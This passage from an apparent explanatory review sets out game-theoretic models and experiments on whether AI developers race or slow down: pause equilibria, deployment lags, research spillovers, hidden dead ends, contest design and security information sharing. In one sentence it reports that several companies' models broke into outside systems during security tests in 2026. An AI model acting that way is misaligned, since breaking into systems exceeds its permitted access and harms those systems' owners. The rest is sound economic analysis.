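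Both ways carry the same risk, a stop that the rival never answers, which costs 1.18 − 0.74 = 0.44 in the example. Let ℓ = p/(1 − p) be the odds that the rival is rational. Then

- going first pays if ℓ is at least 0.44 divided by the gain when the rival does answer;
- stopping together holds if ℓ is at least 0.44 divided by the cost of waiting for confirmation.

With an average lag of two units, the gain is 2.07 and the loss from waiting is 4.55. Converting the odds back into probabilities gives three zones of trust.

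| Probability that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Neither firm ever stops |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop at once, but an endless race is also an equilibrium |
| Above 17% | Stopping at once remains an equilibrium, and two rational firms can no longer be certain to race forever |

The paper puts an upper limit on the chance that, in the top zone, two rational firms race forever. This limit falls with the square of the odds and is about 4 per cent at p = 50 per cent.

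Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a firm learns sooner whether its rival will follow, but it makes stopping together harder to sustain, because a firm loses little by waiting for confirmation. At p ≈ 8 per cent (odds of 0.09), rational firms can stop together if the average lag is longer than about 2.3 units. If the lag is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, they race forever in every equilibrium. Below 0.56, a firm does better by stopping first, and stopping becomes possible again. The assurance is still weak at this level of trust, because even with instant news the upper limit on the chance of an endless race is 30 per cent.

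So a scheme that moderately improves what companies know of each other's pauses could do harm where trust is low. The thresholds of 9 and 17 per cent aren't reassuring either, because they are that low only when disaster is so close that almost any chance of a joint stop is worth taking. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the same formulas imply that neither firm ever stops unless the probability is at least 38 per cent.

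### Slowing down without stopping

A real company can slow down without stopping, and one that pauses, as OpenAI did with some internal work in August 2026, can start again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for both. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. The threshold represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI.

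There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it there is a hazard, which may grow as the firm moves further past the threshold. The hazard continues during a pause until safety catches up. Pacing means letting capability grow only as fast as safety improves, so that the frontier stays at the threshold.

Profit again follows exp(αx − βy), with α greater than β, and the outcome depends on how the hazard from racing compares with two cutoffs. The first is (1 − g)(α − β), the amount by which each firm's profit grows faster if both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below this cutoff, racing is the better choice even for two firms that could act as one. The second is (1 − g)α, the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down when its rival races regardless. It loses this much because the rival's progress damages it either way.

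| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, and no longer a race from every starting point |

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual, rising hazard.

With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 times the initial rate of profit to each firm, and racing is worth 0.345 times. Both firms would prefer to pace, but each races if it expects the other to race. The paper also calculates the result if a leader in such a race slows down until its rival catches up and then races again. This yields 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing throughout. In this middle region the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the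 other, so a believable statement of intent might change it, but at low hazards such a statement would not be enough.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind develops at full speed. If the leader is on the threshold and its lead isn't worth keeping, it develops only as fast as safety advances until the other firm catches up. A small gap between firms was the most dangerous situation in the one-shot models, but here it is normal in a safe industry. However, the firms wait only if safety is close enough behind. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the numbers above, two level firms that have passed the threshold pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. Otherwise they keep racing, even though they would have slowed down if they had started pacing before they passed it.

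Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all make pacing easier to sustain. Sharing safety results would help through the first of these if it raised g. With a constant hazard of 0.4 and the same α and β, racing is the only equilibrium at g = 0.5, both racing and pacing are equilibria at g = 0.7, and pacing is the only equilibrium at g = 0.85. The paper treats g as given, so it doesn't estimate how much sharing would raise it. It also finds that if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, some races persist however close g comes to 1.

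Fudenberg and Koh then let firms react to past conduct as well as present positions. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff and each firm prefers permanent pacing to permanent racing, a threat to race forever after any breach keeps both firms pacing. For level firms with this profit formula, that preference begins at the same lower cutoff as before. If the hazard is below that cutoff, no threat can sustain permanent pacing, and two level firms race in every equilibrium if they also discount the future heavily enough.

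### Capabilities that rivals can't see yet

A firm's threat to retaliate is less effective when the firm has poor information about its rival's progress. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, and the paper represents this delay as a deployment lag, L. In the paper's model, a new capability earns nothing, poses no danger and stays hidden from the rival until L units of time after the firm develops it.

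A firm that secretly goes to full speed can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival responds by racing, but it never makes up the lost ground. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, secret racing is worth

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ exp(−(r − α + βg + λ)s) ds + exp(β(1 − g)L) × ∫ exp(−(r − α + β + λ)s) ds,

with the second integral running from L to infinity. The first term covers the time in which the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the open race that follows. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). The longest lag at which pacing survives is the one that makes the two equal.

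The paper's formal result again has three parts. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. In between, pacing survives up to a definite maximum (as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff). For α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, the formula gives these maximum lags:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
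|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

Raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the permissible lag about seven times as long. Nobody knows the real hazard precisely enough to turn this into a number of months. The direction of the effect is clearer, and it supports disclosing internal capabilities before release.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator for this purpose, who works inside a company and has access to its unreleased models. They name METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. But such an evaluator shortens the lag only if its findings reach the rival, or if the rival can count on the evaluator to raise an alarm.

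The result assumes that both firms have been pacing and know it, so it applies to whether a slowdown can last, not to how one begins. It also assumes that an unreleased model is harmless, which is doubtful because several companies' models broke into outside systems during security tests in 2026. If internal models are dangerous, a firm that races in secret faces the danger before it earns the profit, which makes secret racing less attractive than the formula suggests. However, its rival is also exposed to that danger and can't see it.

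### Why the one-shot models gave a different answer

In the one-shot races, the leader can use a rival's capability level only to judge how much safety it can maintain while staying ahead, because no company gets a chance to respond to another's restraint. Over time, capability results also show how fast a rival is moving, since a company can compare results from a few months apart. A company that can see its rival slow down can slow down in return, and the rival knows this when it chooses its own pace. A published benchmark score can therefore prompt a company to speed up or help rivals sustain a mutual slowdown, depending largely on whether the company that reads it expects to have time to respond.

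It also matters whether the contest has a final round. In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, profits continue indefinitely and grow gradually with a firm's lead. If a company believed that the next model would decide the contest, it would expect no later round in which a rival could punish or reward it, and it would be back in the one-shot race. Both papers also leave out the central choice in that race, how careful to be about safety, because their firms decide only how fast to go. A company could keep to the agreed pace and still skimp on testing.

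Publishing methods could slow a race in a different way. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each devote a fixed share of their computing power to capability research. He studies the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, this period lasts 18 months if the companies race and 69 months if they follow a common rule on research shares.

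In Gan's ideal case, every company publishes its capability findings immediately, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. No company could get ahead, so none would gain by moving faster. Each would also bear all the danger its research added, because its discoveries would advance every other company's models too. This does not depend on reciprocity. Bostrom feared that shared algorithms would shrink the leader's margin, but in Gan's ideal case there is no margin to defend. Partial or late publication would not have the same effect, and Gan concedes that real releases are delayed, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals.

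Gan takes the 18 months, and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies spend half their computing power on research. The 18 and 69 months are therefore not forecasts. In the model, when one company slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, and this result depends less on these figures.

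### What the results need in order to hold

A slowdown is easiest with two firms. The upper limit under perfect observation still holds with more firms, but *Racing to Ruin* analyses uncertainty only for two. If each of six developers independently had a 90 per cent chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all six were willing would be 53 per cent. In Gan's model, adding companies also makes each company race harder, if the total hazard at a given research share stays the same.

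Both papers by Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms know the hazard and agree on it, which frontier developers do not. In the market-share example, a firm that estimated the starting hazard at 0.1 would calculate an upper limit of 5.20, and one that estimated it at 0.4 would calculate 1.73. The firm with the higher estimate could stop and then see its rival continue in good faith. Sharing safety results might bring the two estimates together, which is probably its most useful effect in these models. It wouldn't necessarily slow the race, because a finding that the danger is smaller than the firms had feared raises the limit.

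The first paper's results also depend on the danger ending when development does. The paper considers an alternative in which the danger persists at the highest level reached, as it might if dangerous models stayed in use. Stopping then protects firms much less, and they stop only once the marginal log profit falls to λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. In the market-share example, this ratio never exceeds 0.4, while the marginal log profit of two level firms stays at 0.8, so the race has no upper limit. A uniformly higher hazard even prolongs the race, because firms that already expect disaster have little left to protect. The second paper is less pessimistic here because its safety threshold keeps rising during a pause.

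These models assume that a firm always has accurate information about whether its rival has stopped and what level it has reached. A real company would gain by announcing a pause and secretly continuing, so its competitors have reason to doubt the announcement. The relevant lag is therefore the time until they can verify the pause. A misleading benchmark score could also make a firm think its rival had broken a slowdown. If firms respond to any breach by racing forever, one such error could end a slowdown that both had kept to.

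Both papers also assume that research costs nothing. A real company that pauses saves money on staff and electricity, though not on the data centres it has already paid for, and those savings make restraint easier. Because the models leave out the cost of research, they can explain how fast firms choose to go, but not whether learning about a rival makes the industry spend more or less.

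## The economics of shared research: what happens to total investment

Since the 1980s, economists have studied how research spending in ordinary industries changes when firms share their findings. Sharing saves firms from repeating each other's work, but it also gives them less reason to pay for their own research.

A fall in research spending doesn't show by itself that sharing results has done harm. Spending can fall because developers duplicate less work, which gives the industry the same knowledge for less money, or because they have weaker incentives to invest, which can leave it with less knowledge.

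### Two firms that use each other's research

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, modelled two firms that make the same product. Its price is a − bQ, where Q is the total amount the firms sell. Before any research, each unit costs c to make. If firm i does an amount of research xᵢ, its own unit cost falls by xᵢ and its rival's falls by βxᵢ. Firm i's unit cost is therefore

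c − xᵢ − βxⱼ,

where β is the spillover, from 0 (the rival gets nothing) to 1 (the rival benefits as much as the firm that paid). An amount x of research costs γx²/2, so doing twice as much costs four times as much. The firms choose their research first and then decide how much to produce.

Working backwards, firm i's output comes to

[(a − c) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ] / 3b.

A firm's output depends twice as much on its own cost as on its rival's. A unit of its own research lowers its own cost by 1 and its rival's by β, which gives the factor 2 − β. The more the rival benefits, the less the firm gains. Each firm adds research until another unit would cost as much as it would earn, and if the two decide separately, each does

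x = (a − c)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)).

If they choose research together to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for customers, each does

x = (a − c)(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²).

With b = 1 and γ = 2, these formulas give the following amounts, in multiples of a − c:

| Spillover β | Own research, decided separately | Cost reduction per firm | Own research, decided jointly | Cost reduction per firm |
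|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.400 | 0.800 |

When the firms decide separately, each does half as much research at full spillover as at none, and spends a quarter as much on it. Its production costs still fall by the same amount, because at full spillover it also gets everything its rival discovers. Costs fall furthest at β = 0.5, whatever the values of b and γ. Some sharing therefore gives this industry more progress for less money, but increasing it beyond β = 0.5 reduces progress.

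At full spillover, each firm earns 60 per cent more profit than with no spillover, because it spends so much less on research. Two companies may therefore be willing to share everything even though they end up doing less research, so their willingness is not evidence that sharing encourages investment.

The article doesn't cover one-sided disclosure, but the same steps apply to it. With the numbers above, a firm that gives away all its research and gets none back cuts its research to a quarter of the no-sharing level and earns 60 per cent less profit. Its rival does 50 per cent more research. Total research falls, but total spending rises by about 16 per cent because one firm now does most of the research and each additional unit costs more than the last. If only one developer publishes its methods, the industry's spending could therefore rise while that developer's own spending falls.

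### When joint decisions reverse the fall

Firms that set their research levels jointly do more research than firms that decide separately if the spillover, β, is above 0.5, and less if it is below. When the spillover is low, a firm's research mostly takes customers from its rival, so firms that decide together hold back. When it is high, the research also lowers the rival's costs enough to benefit the rival on balance, and firms that decide together take that benefit into account. If two firms move from separate decisions with no spillover to joint decisions with full sharing, their research rises from 0.286 to 0.400 and their research spending almost doubles.

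Sharing results is therefore different from setting budgets together, though a research consortium may do both. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange findings but set their own budgets, so AI developers with this arrangement seem closer to the separate-decision columns. This is an inference from the model, which has only two firms and no uncertainty about what research will produce.

β depends on the kind of research and on who belongs to the agreement, as well as on what firms agree to disclose. In a 1990 erratum to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expect general research to spill over more than work on a particular application, and research on standardised products more than research on distinctive ones. They also expect members of a research agreement to learn more than outsiders, with β reaching 1 where members communicate perfectly and use everything they learn, for instance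 in shared laboratories. If the same holds for AI, a general training technique already spreads further than the tuning of one company's product, so a promise to publish the technique changes less. Nobody knows β among frontier developers with any precision, so we can't say whether it is above or below 0.5.

Whether separate research falls also depends on how the model divides the work. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that run joint and separate projects at the same time. In that model, information sharing between the partners increases both kinds of research, and joint projects make up between 20 and 80 per cent of the total.

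d'Aspremont and Jacquemin found that even firms that decide jointly do less research than would be best for firms and customers together. Their standard counts profits and consumers' gains but no accidents. For safety research the shortfall is plainly bad. For capability research it might be welcome, if the main worry is that AI is advancing too fast.

### Why firms hide dead ends

In the spillover model, a rival's research always adds something new, so sharing results saves no duplicated work. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) studies firms that repeat each other's failures. The details below come from the 2013 working paper of the same title.

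Two firms start on a risky line of research, such as a new type of drug. A result on this line is either valuable or shows that the line is a dead end. Either firm can switch to a safe line, where a result always has some value but is worth less than a success on the risky line. The first firm to finish a line takes the whole reward. Each firm sees its rival's successes, for example through patents, but not its failures or which line it is working on.

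A firm that reaches a dead end switches to the safe line and says nothing. While its rival continues on the worthless line, the firm has the safe one to itself. The rival wastes money in the meantime, and it may also draw the wrong conclusion from silence. If it has seen no patent for a long time, it begins to suspect that the other firm has hit a dead end and is hiding it. Let µ be the initial chance that the line is good and λ the rate at which the other firm gets results. After a time t with no news, and no result of its own, a firm's estimate of that chance is

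µ / (1 + (1 − µ)λt).

In the numerical example of Akcigit and Liu (2013), the weaker firm starts with an estimate of about 17 per cent that a research line is good, and its rival gets results at a rate of 6.5 per cent a month. After 36 months of silence from the rival, the estimate is about 6 per cent, and the weaker firm gives up on a line that may still be good. If the firms told each other about dead ends, silence would mean only that neither had found anything yet, and both would continue.

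The example uses figures for the pharmaceutical industry:

| For each successful risky drug | Firms hide dead ends | Firms share them |
|---|---|---|
| Research time, both firms together | 14.9 years | 11 years |
| Spending | $499 million | $382 million |

In a model of two drug firms, hiding dead ends destroys 12 to 13 per cent of the value the firms could create together, nearly all of it because one firm repeats the other's failures. Sharing dead ends cuts spending per drug by 23 per cent, and the only work lost is work that could not have succeeded. Because these results come from a model rather than measurements of real drug companies, the direction of the effects is more reliable than the percentages.

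The loss is large even when firms have little reason to hide their results. If a result on the safe line is worth only one dollar more than the research that produces it, firms still hide their dead ends and together lose about $19 million. Akcigit and Liu suggest that firms report failures to a mediator, who collects a fee from the other firm. In the one-dollar case, fees of 50 and 20 cents are enough to get firms to report, because they gain so little by hiding. If the safe result is worth $10 million more than its research, the fees rise to $4.7 million and $1.8 million and recover about $22 million. The firms need a mediator because a buyer who has inspected a finding no longer has to pay for it. The mediator must also be able to check that a dead end is real, and Akcigit and Liu don't claim that their scheme is practical.

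AI developers have a similar reason to keep quiet about training methods that failed. Under the model, sharing these failures would make capability research cheaper and faster, which has both benefits and drawbacks for anyone who wants more time for safety work. Failed safeguards are better candidates for sharing. A developer gains little from a rival's wasted safety work if an accident at the rival would hurt the whole industry, so it should be easier to persuade to share, though it may still fear looking careless.

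### Whether to announce a success early

A success also gives rivals information, which can make them try harder or give up. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) studies this effect when an organiser offers a prize for an invention that may be impossible. The organiser needs only one success and chooses how to split the prize and what to reveal before the deadline.

The obvious contest design gives the whole prize to the first contestant to succeed and announces the success at once, so no one keeps working for a prize that has already been won. But until there is an announcement, contestants also know that everyone has failed so far, which makes the invention look less feasible. They stop when they think the probability that the invention is possible is below k/(λw), where k is the cost of effort, λ is the rate at which a contestant succeeds if the invention is possible,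 and w is the prize.

The organiser can instead say nothing until the deadline and split the prize equally among all who succeed. A contestant who has not yet succeeded can then hope that someone else has, which would mean that the invention is possible and that a share of the prize is still available. Secrecy works only if the prize is shared, because if the first to succeed took it all, contestants would fear that it was already gone and would stop earlier.

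Halac and colleagues found simple conditions for choosing between the two, among contests that never give an earlier success a smaller share than a later one:

- With N contestants, secrecy and equal shares are best if λw/N > k, so that each would keep working even if all the others had succeeded.
- An immediate announcement and a single winner are best if λw/2 < k, so that nobody would work for half the prize.
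- In between, the organiser should divide the prize equally and announce only when a certain number have succeeded. This is the largest n for which λw/n is at least k.

In one of their examples, the prize is 1, λ is 1.5, k is 0.4 and there is a 95 per cent chance that the invention is possible. For three contestants, their formulas give a 94.8 per cent chance of success with secrecy and equal shares, and 93.2 per cent with announcements and a single winner. The difference looks small because the chance can't exceed 95 per cent. If the invention is possible, secrecy and equal shares reduce the risk of missing it from 1.9 to 0.2 per cent.

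Nobody runs the AI market as a contest, so contest theory applies to it only by analogy. News that one company has achieved a capability should encourage the others if several can profit from it, since they no longer doubt that it is feasible, but should discourage them if the first company would take almost all the profit. News that every company has failed discourages them in both cases. An evaluator that regularly publishes results, including the tasks that no model can do, might therefore slow some capability research. The theory's advice is meant for an organiser who wants to make an invention as likely as possible, so a government that fears a particular capability would want to reverse it.

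### When shared security information replaces spending

In computer security, as in AI safety, a firm spends money to prevent harm and can tell its competitors what it has learned. Two models of this kind of sharing give different results for how much firms spend.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) considers two firms that each want to protect one set of data. When they share information, part of each firm's security spending also protects the other, so each spends less than it would alone. Each firm's security may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how easily its partner's spending can replace its own.

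In a made-up example of perfect replacement, each of two firms would spend 10 if it acted alone. If 40 per cent of each firm's spending also protects the other, each needs to spend only about 7.1, because it gets the equivalent of about 2.9 from its partner. Total spending falls from 20 to about 14.3, and both firms are as secure as before.

Gordon and colleagues count this as a gain, because any level of security now costs less. But the agreement is hard to keep, because a firm in their model gains nothing from the information it gives its partner, so it does better by taking its partner's information and sharing little of its own. If both firms do this, they invest too little in security. The researchers conclude that firms need some further incentive, even when the rules require them to share. They also assume that a firm neither gains nor loses when its competitor suffers a break-in.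 If the competitor's customers would switch to the firm, it would have another reason to withhold information.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, added customers to the analysis. In their model, two firms sell similar products, and better security and more sharing both increase demand and reduce the pressure to compete on price. When one firm shares or invests more, the other responds by sharing and investing more too, so economists call these choices strategic complements. The effect is stronger for larger firms and for products that are closer substitutes, so by this account fierce competitors have the most to gain from sharing.

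Sharing can also harm firms in this model, because information may leak. Gal-Or and Ghose mention a security company that cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security problems, after claiming that the centre had passed its reports to third parties. Even when sharing benefits them, firms share less than would be best for society, so a publicly funded scheme would have to offer them an extra incentive.

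Much of the difference between the models comes from how security affects sales in each. If a firm buys security only to avoid its own losses, a partner's information can replace its own spending. If customers notice security and buy more from a whole industry that seems safe, sharing can make further spending worthwhile. Both effects probably apply to AI safety to some degree. A business choosing a model for sensitive work may ask how well it resists attack, but few customers would pay more because a developer had ruled out some remote catastrophe. Sharing results about everyday reliability is therefore more likely to encourage spending than sharing results about rare disasters, though this inference goes beyond either model.

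### What a score or a safety technique would change

The spillover model fits shared methods because a rival can use them to lower its own costs. Benchmark scores don't lower anyone's costs and are more like the figures on demand and costs that firms exchange through trade associations. Gordon and colleagues report that economists' findings about these exchanges depend heavily on assumptions, such as whether the information concerns the whole market or one firm's costs, and whether firms compete on price or quantity. Most of these models also assume that firms tell the truth. In an exception from 1993, the economist Ziv found that a firm will claim lower costs than it has so that competitors leave it more of the market. A developer has a similar reason to make its model look stronger than it is.

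d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's equations can give an idea of how a changed belief might affect investment. Suppose a score convinces a firm that its rival does more research than it had thought, by 0.10 in the units of the table, and the firm can still adjust its own plans. With b = 1 and γ = 2, it cuts its research by 0.04 if the spillover is zero, because its rival's lower costs leave it fewer customers. At full spillover it raises its research by about 0.01, because its own costs have fallen as well. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) describes a similar ambiguity in the wider literature, where more competition can raise or lower research, partly depending on whether the firms' investments are strategic complements. The expectation that news of a strong rival always makes a company spend more thus has no general support in theory. It is most plausible where being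 slightly ahead wins a great deal.

A shared safety technique makes a given level of safety easier to reach, and a developer can use the gain for more safety or more speed. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives some idea of how developers would divide it. If a shared technique halves the speed that every team gives up for each point of safety, the effect on the race is the same as doubling µ, the range of capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 that started at µ = 2, the risk of disaster falls from 41.7 to 22.9 per cent if they know each other's capabilities, and from 33.3 to 8.3 per cent if each knows only its own.

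With public information, a leader that was less than half safe doubles its safety without getting faster, while one that was already fully safe uses the whole saving to go faster. In this model of incentives in an extreme race, a shared technique therefore improves safety most among developers that were cutting corners. The calculation leaves out any harm from capable models arriving sooner, and it assumes the technique only makes safety easier to achieve. A technique that also makes the model easier to sell is partly a capability method, so sharing it also creates the spillover problem.

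## Experiments on races and contests

The models assume that every player works out the best response to its rivals, while experiments show what people actually do. Researchers can also randomly assign what each participant learns about a rival, which nobody can do with frontier developers. Economists have done this in online software contests, revealing or hiding contestants' scores in one case and their working code in another. In a more recent experiment that is closer to AI, pairs of people play competing developers, but every player has the same view of the rival.

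### Revealing scores

Kaggle is a website where organisations offer prizes for the most accurate predictions, such as which species of plankton appears in an image. It scores each entry automatically and posts the scores on a public leaderboard while the contest is running. In theory, a contestant who sees a strong rival may either give up or realise that winning will take more work.

Lemus and Marshall (2021), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, measured the effect of leaderboards in two ways. They first studied 57 large Kaggle contests, with an average prize of about $30,000 and an average of 894 teams. All 57 had a leaderboard, so the researchers needed a model to estimate what would have happened without one. In the model, a contestant who has just submitted an entry learns what another attempt would cost, then tries again if the better chance of a prize is worth that cost and quits if it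 isn't. A leaderboard lets contestants consider everyone's scores when they decide, instead of only their own. Lemus and Marshall estimated costs and abilities from contestants' actual decisions, then calculated how the same people would have behaved without a leaderboard.

By this estimate, a leaderboard increases the number of entries by 21 per cent on average and the best score by 1.7 per cent. Stronger contestants submit most of the extra entries. The leaderboard tends to add more entries when an attempt is expensive relative to the prize, because contestants who can't see their rivals' scores quit early to avoid wasting work. It also tends to add more when strong contestants' scores vary widely and the lead changes often.

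For the second test, which doesn't depend on the model, Lemus and Marshall set up 44 Kaggle contests for students at the University of Illinois and randomly chose half of them to have a leaderboard. The contests with a leaderboard had significantly more entries and significantly higher best scores.

This is the nearest experimental counterpart to publishing capability results, and it suggests that published scores make competitors work harder and do slightly better. Frontier AI also seems to meet both conditions for a larger effect, since training an AI model is expensive and the lead changes often. But in the study's model, the leaderboard works by keeping people from quitting. Kaggle contestants can quit at any time, whereas a developer that has already paid for its data centres will seldom leave the market over a disappointing score. The developer might still change its budget or release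 date, options for which contestants had no real equivalent.

The contests also had nothing like a safety precaution that an entrant could skip to save time, so they provide some evidence about investment and pace but none about safety. Kaggle's scores were unusually trustworthy because the site computed them itself and held back part of the test data to decide the winner, which left contestants little to gain from tuning their entries to the public score. The correlation between the public and final scores was 0.99. By contrast, an AI developer that publishes its own benchmark results can choose the benchmarks.

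### Revealing working solutions

Competitors can learn from a rival's score that a better result is possible, and seeing the rival's working code also shows them how to achieve it. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested the effect of sharing code on TopCoder, a platform for programming contests. Harvard Medical School supplied the problem, which was to write a program that identifies the gene segments making up a large set of genetic sequences as accurately and quickly as possible.

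733 people signed up for the two-week contest, 44 per cent of them professionals and the rest students. The researchers ranked them by skill and, from each successive set of three, randomly assigned one person to each of three groups. In the first group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the end. In the second, code became visible after one week. In the third, everyone could read every submission as soon as it arrived. All three groups could see scores and rankings throughout, so the comparison is about sharing methods rather than capability results.

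| | Code hidden until the end | Code open in the second week | Code open throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| 90th percentile of final scores | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

With open code, fewer people took part, and those who answered a survey reported 10 hours of work on average, against 14.1 hours with hidden code. If they were typical, total working time fell by about half. Yet the best program was much better than with hidden code, although the median contestant scored no better. Of the 33 active contestants in the open group, 30 read other people's code, looking at 34 submissions each on average. Most of them then improved on the leading programs instead of developing their own approach.

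In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's spillover model, two firms that share everything do half as much research as two that share nothing, but make the same progress. The TopCoder contestants who shared did about half as much work as those who didn't, and got further. So if AI developers began to publish their training methods and then spent less on research, the fall in spending would be poor evidence of a slowdown, because progress could be speeding up.

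There are two reasons not to rely on the exact figures. In the open group, half the prize money went to the people whose earlier code the winners credited, so first place earned $250 a week instead of $500. Contestants may have worked less because rivals could copy them, because the top prize was smaller, or both. The number of submissions may also exaggerate the drop in effort, since a contestant who can read someone else's failed attempt doesn't need to repeat it.

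The fall in participation is less certain than Boudreau and Lakhani suggest. They call it statistically significant, and more so after adjusting for skill, but a standard test on the raw counts (46 of 245 people against 33 of 244) shows that a gap at least that large would occur by chance 11 per cent of the time. The difference in quality is based on only one group under each rule. When code is open, one exceptional contestant can raise everyone else's scores, so the best score in that group might depend heavily on who happened to be in it. It is somewhat reassuring that the group whose code opened halfway falls between the other two on participation, submissions, variety and best score.

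The loss of variety matters more for safeguards than for this contest. The genetics problem had an automatic score, so contestants could see which approach was worth copying. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that on other problems, openness may lock people into an inferior approach. Safety has no such score, so developers might settle on the first safeguard that looked good. If they all used the same one, an attacker who defeated it once could defeat it everywhere. This is a reason to share evidence of how safeguards fail along with the safeguards.

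### Revealing moves

The race models centre on how much safety to give up for speed, a choice the contests left out. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gave that choice to people recruited online. Each participant played a company in a technological race against one other person. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe, which moved a company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved it forward by 1.5.

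The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The company with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Unsafe also paid slightly more in each round, but it risked a setback, in which the winner would lose everything earned in the race. This risk equalled the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A loser never suffered a setback, and one player's setback did not harm the other player.

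The researchers' payoff formulas give these expected earnings, in points, for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, the best choice depends on the rival, as in the table illustrating Askell and colleagues' argument. Under their inequality, Safe is the better choice at 60 per cent only if the rival has at least a 68 per cent chance of choosing Safe. At 90 per cent, a 3 per cent chance is enough.

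If players had reasoned this way, those in the 90 per cent group would have been far more careful than those in the 60 per cent group. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted a difference in that direction before collecting the data, but found none. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. They also predicted that players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice of gambles in a separate task, would influence how often players chose Unsafe, and this prediction failed too.

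The calculations above leave out the option of choosing Unsafe only occasionally. A player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds beats a rival who is always Safe, with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback at the highest setting. Players in every group may therefore have had good reason to take some risks, but that doesn't explain why they chose Unsafe more than half the time.

In the 10 per cent group, the figure was 64 per cent. The researchers added this group after seeing the first results. South Africans made up 69 per cent of it, compared with 23 and 43 per cent of the other two groups. Once the researchers allowed for nationality and other characteristics, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

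After both predictions had failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Such a search is more likely to produce a chance finding than a test planned in advance. The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals. In the fullest analysis, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round was 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who had just chosen Safe and would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option, this raises the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 to 65 per cent. The type of analysis the researchers had planned, which gives each pair its own baseline, produced a coefficient of only 0.282 (p = 0.057), so part of the larger figure may reflect lasting differences between pairs.

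The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe. The coefficient was −0.296 for each step of the lead (p = 0.048), enough to lower a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43 per cent. This effect was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. The same analysis implies that players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead, and across all situations a lead made no clear difference. Players also get ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than their rivals, so the effect of a lead is hard to separate from the habits that produced it.

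Every player saw the rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, so the experiment can't show whether players would have been safer if they had known less. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend more transparency as one way to stop unsafe behaviour from spreading. Their results are compatible with that advice, but also with the opposite advice. If people copy what they see, transparency encourages shortcuts as well as precautions, and players in this experiment could see more shortcuts than precautions.

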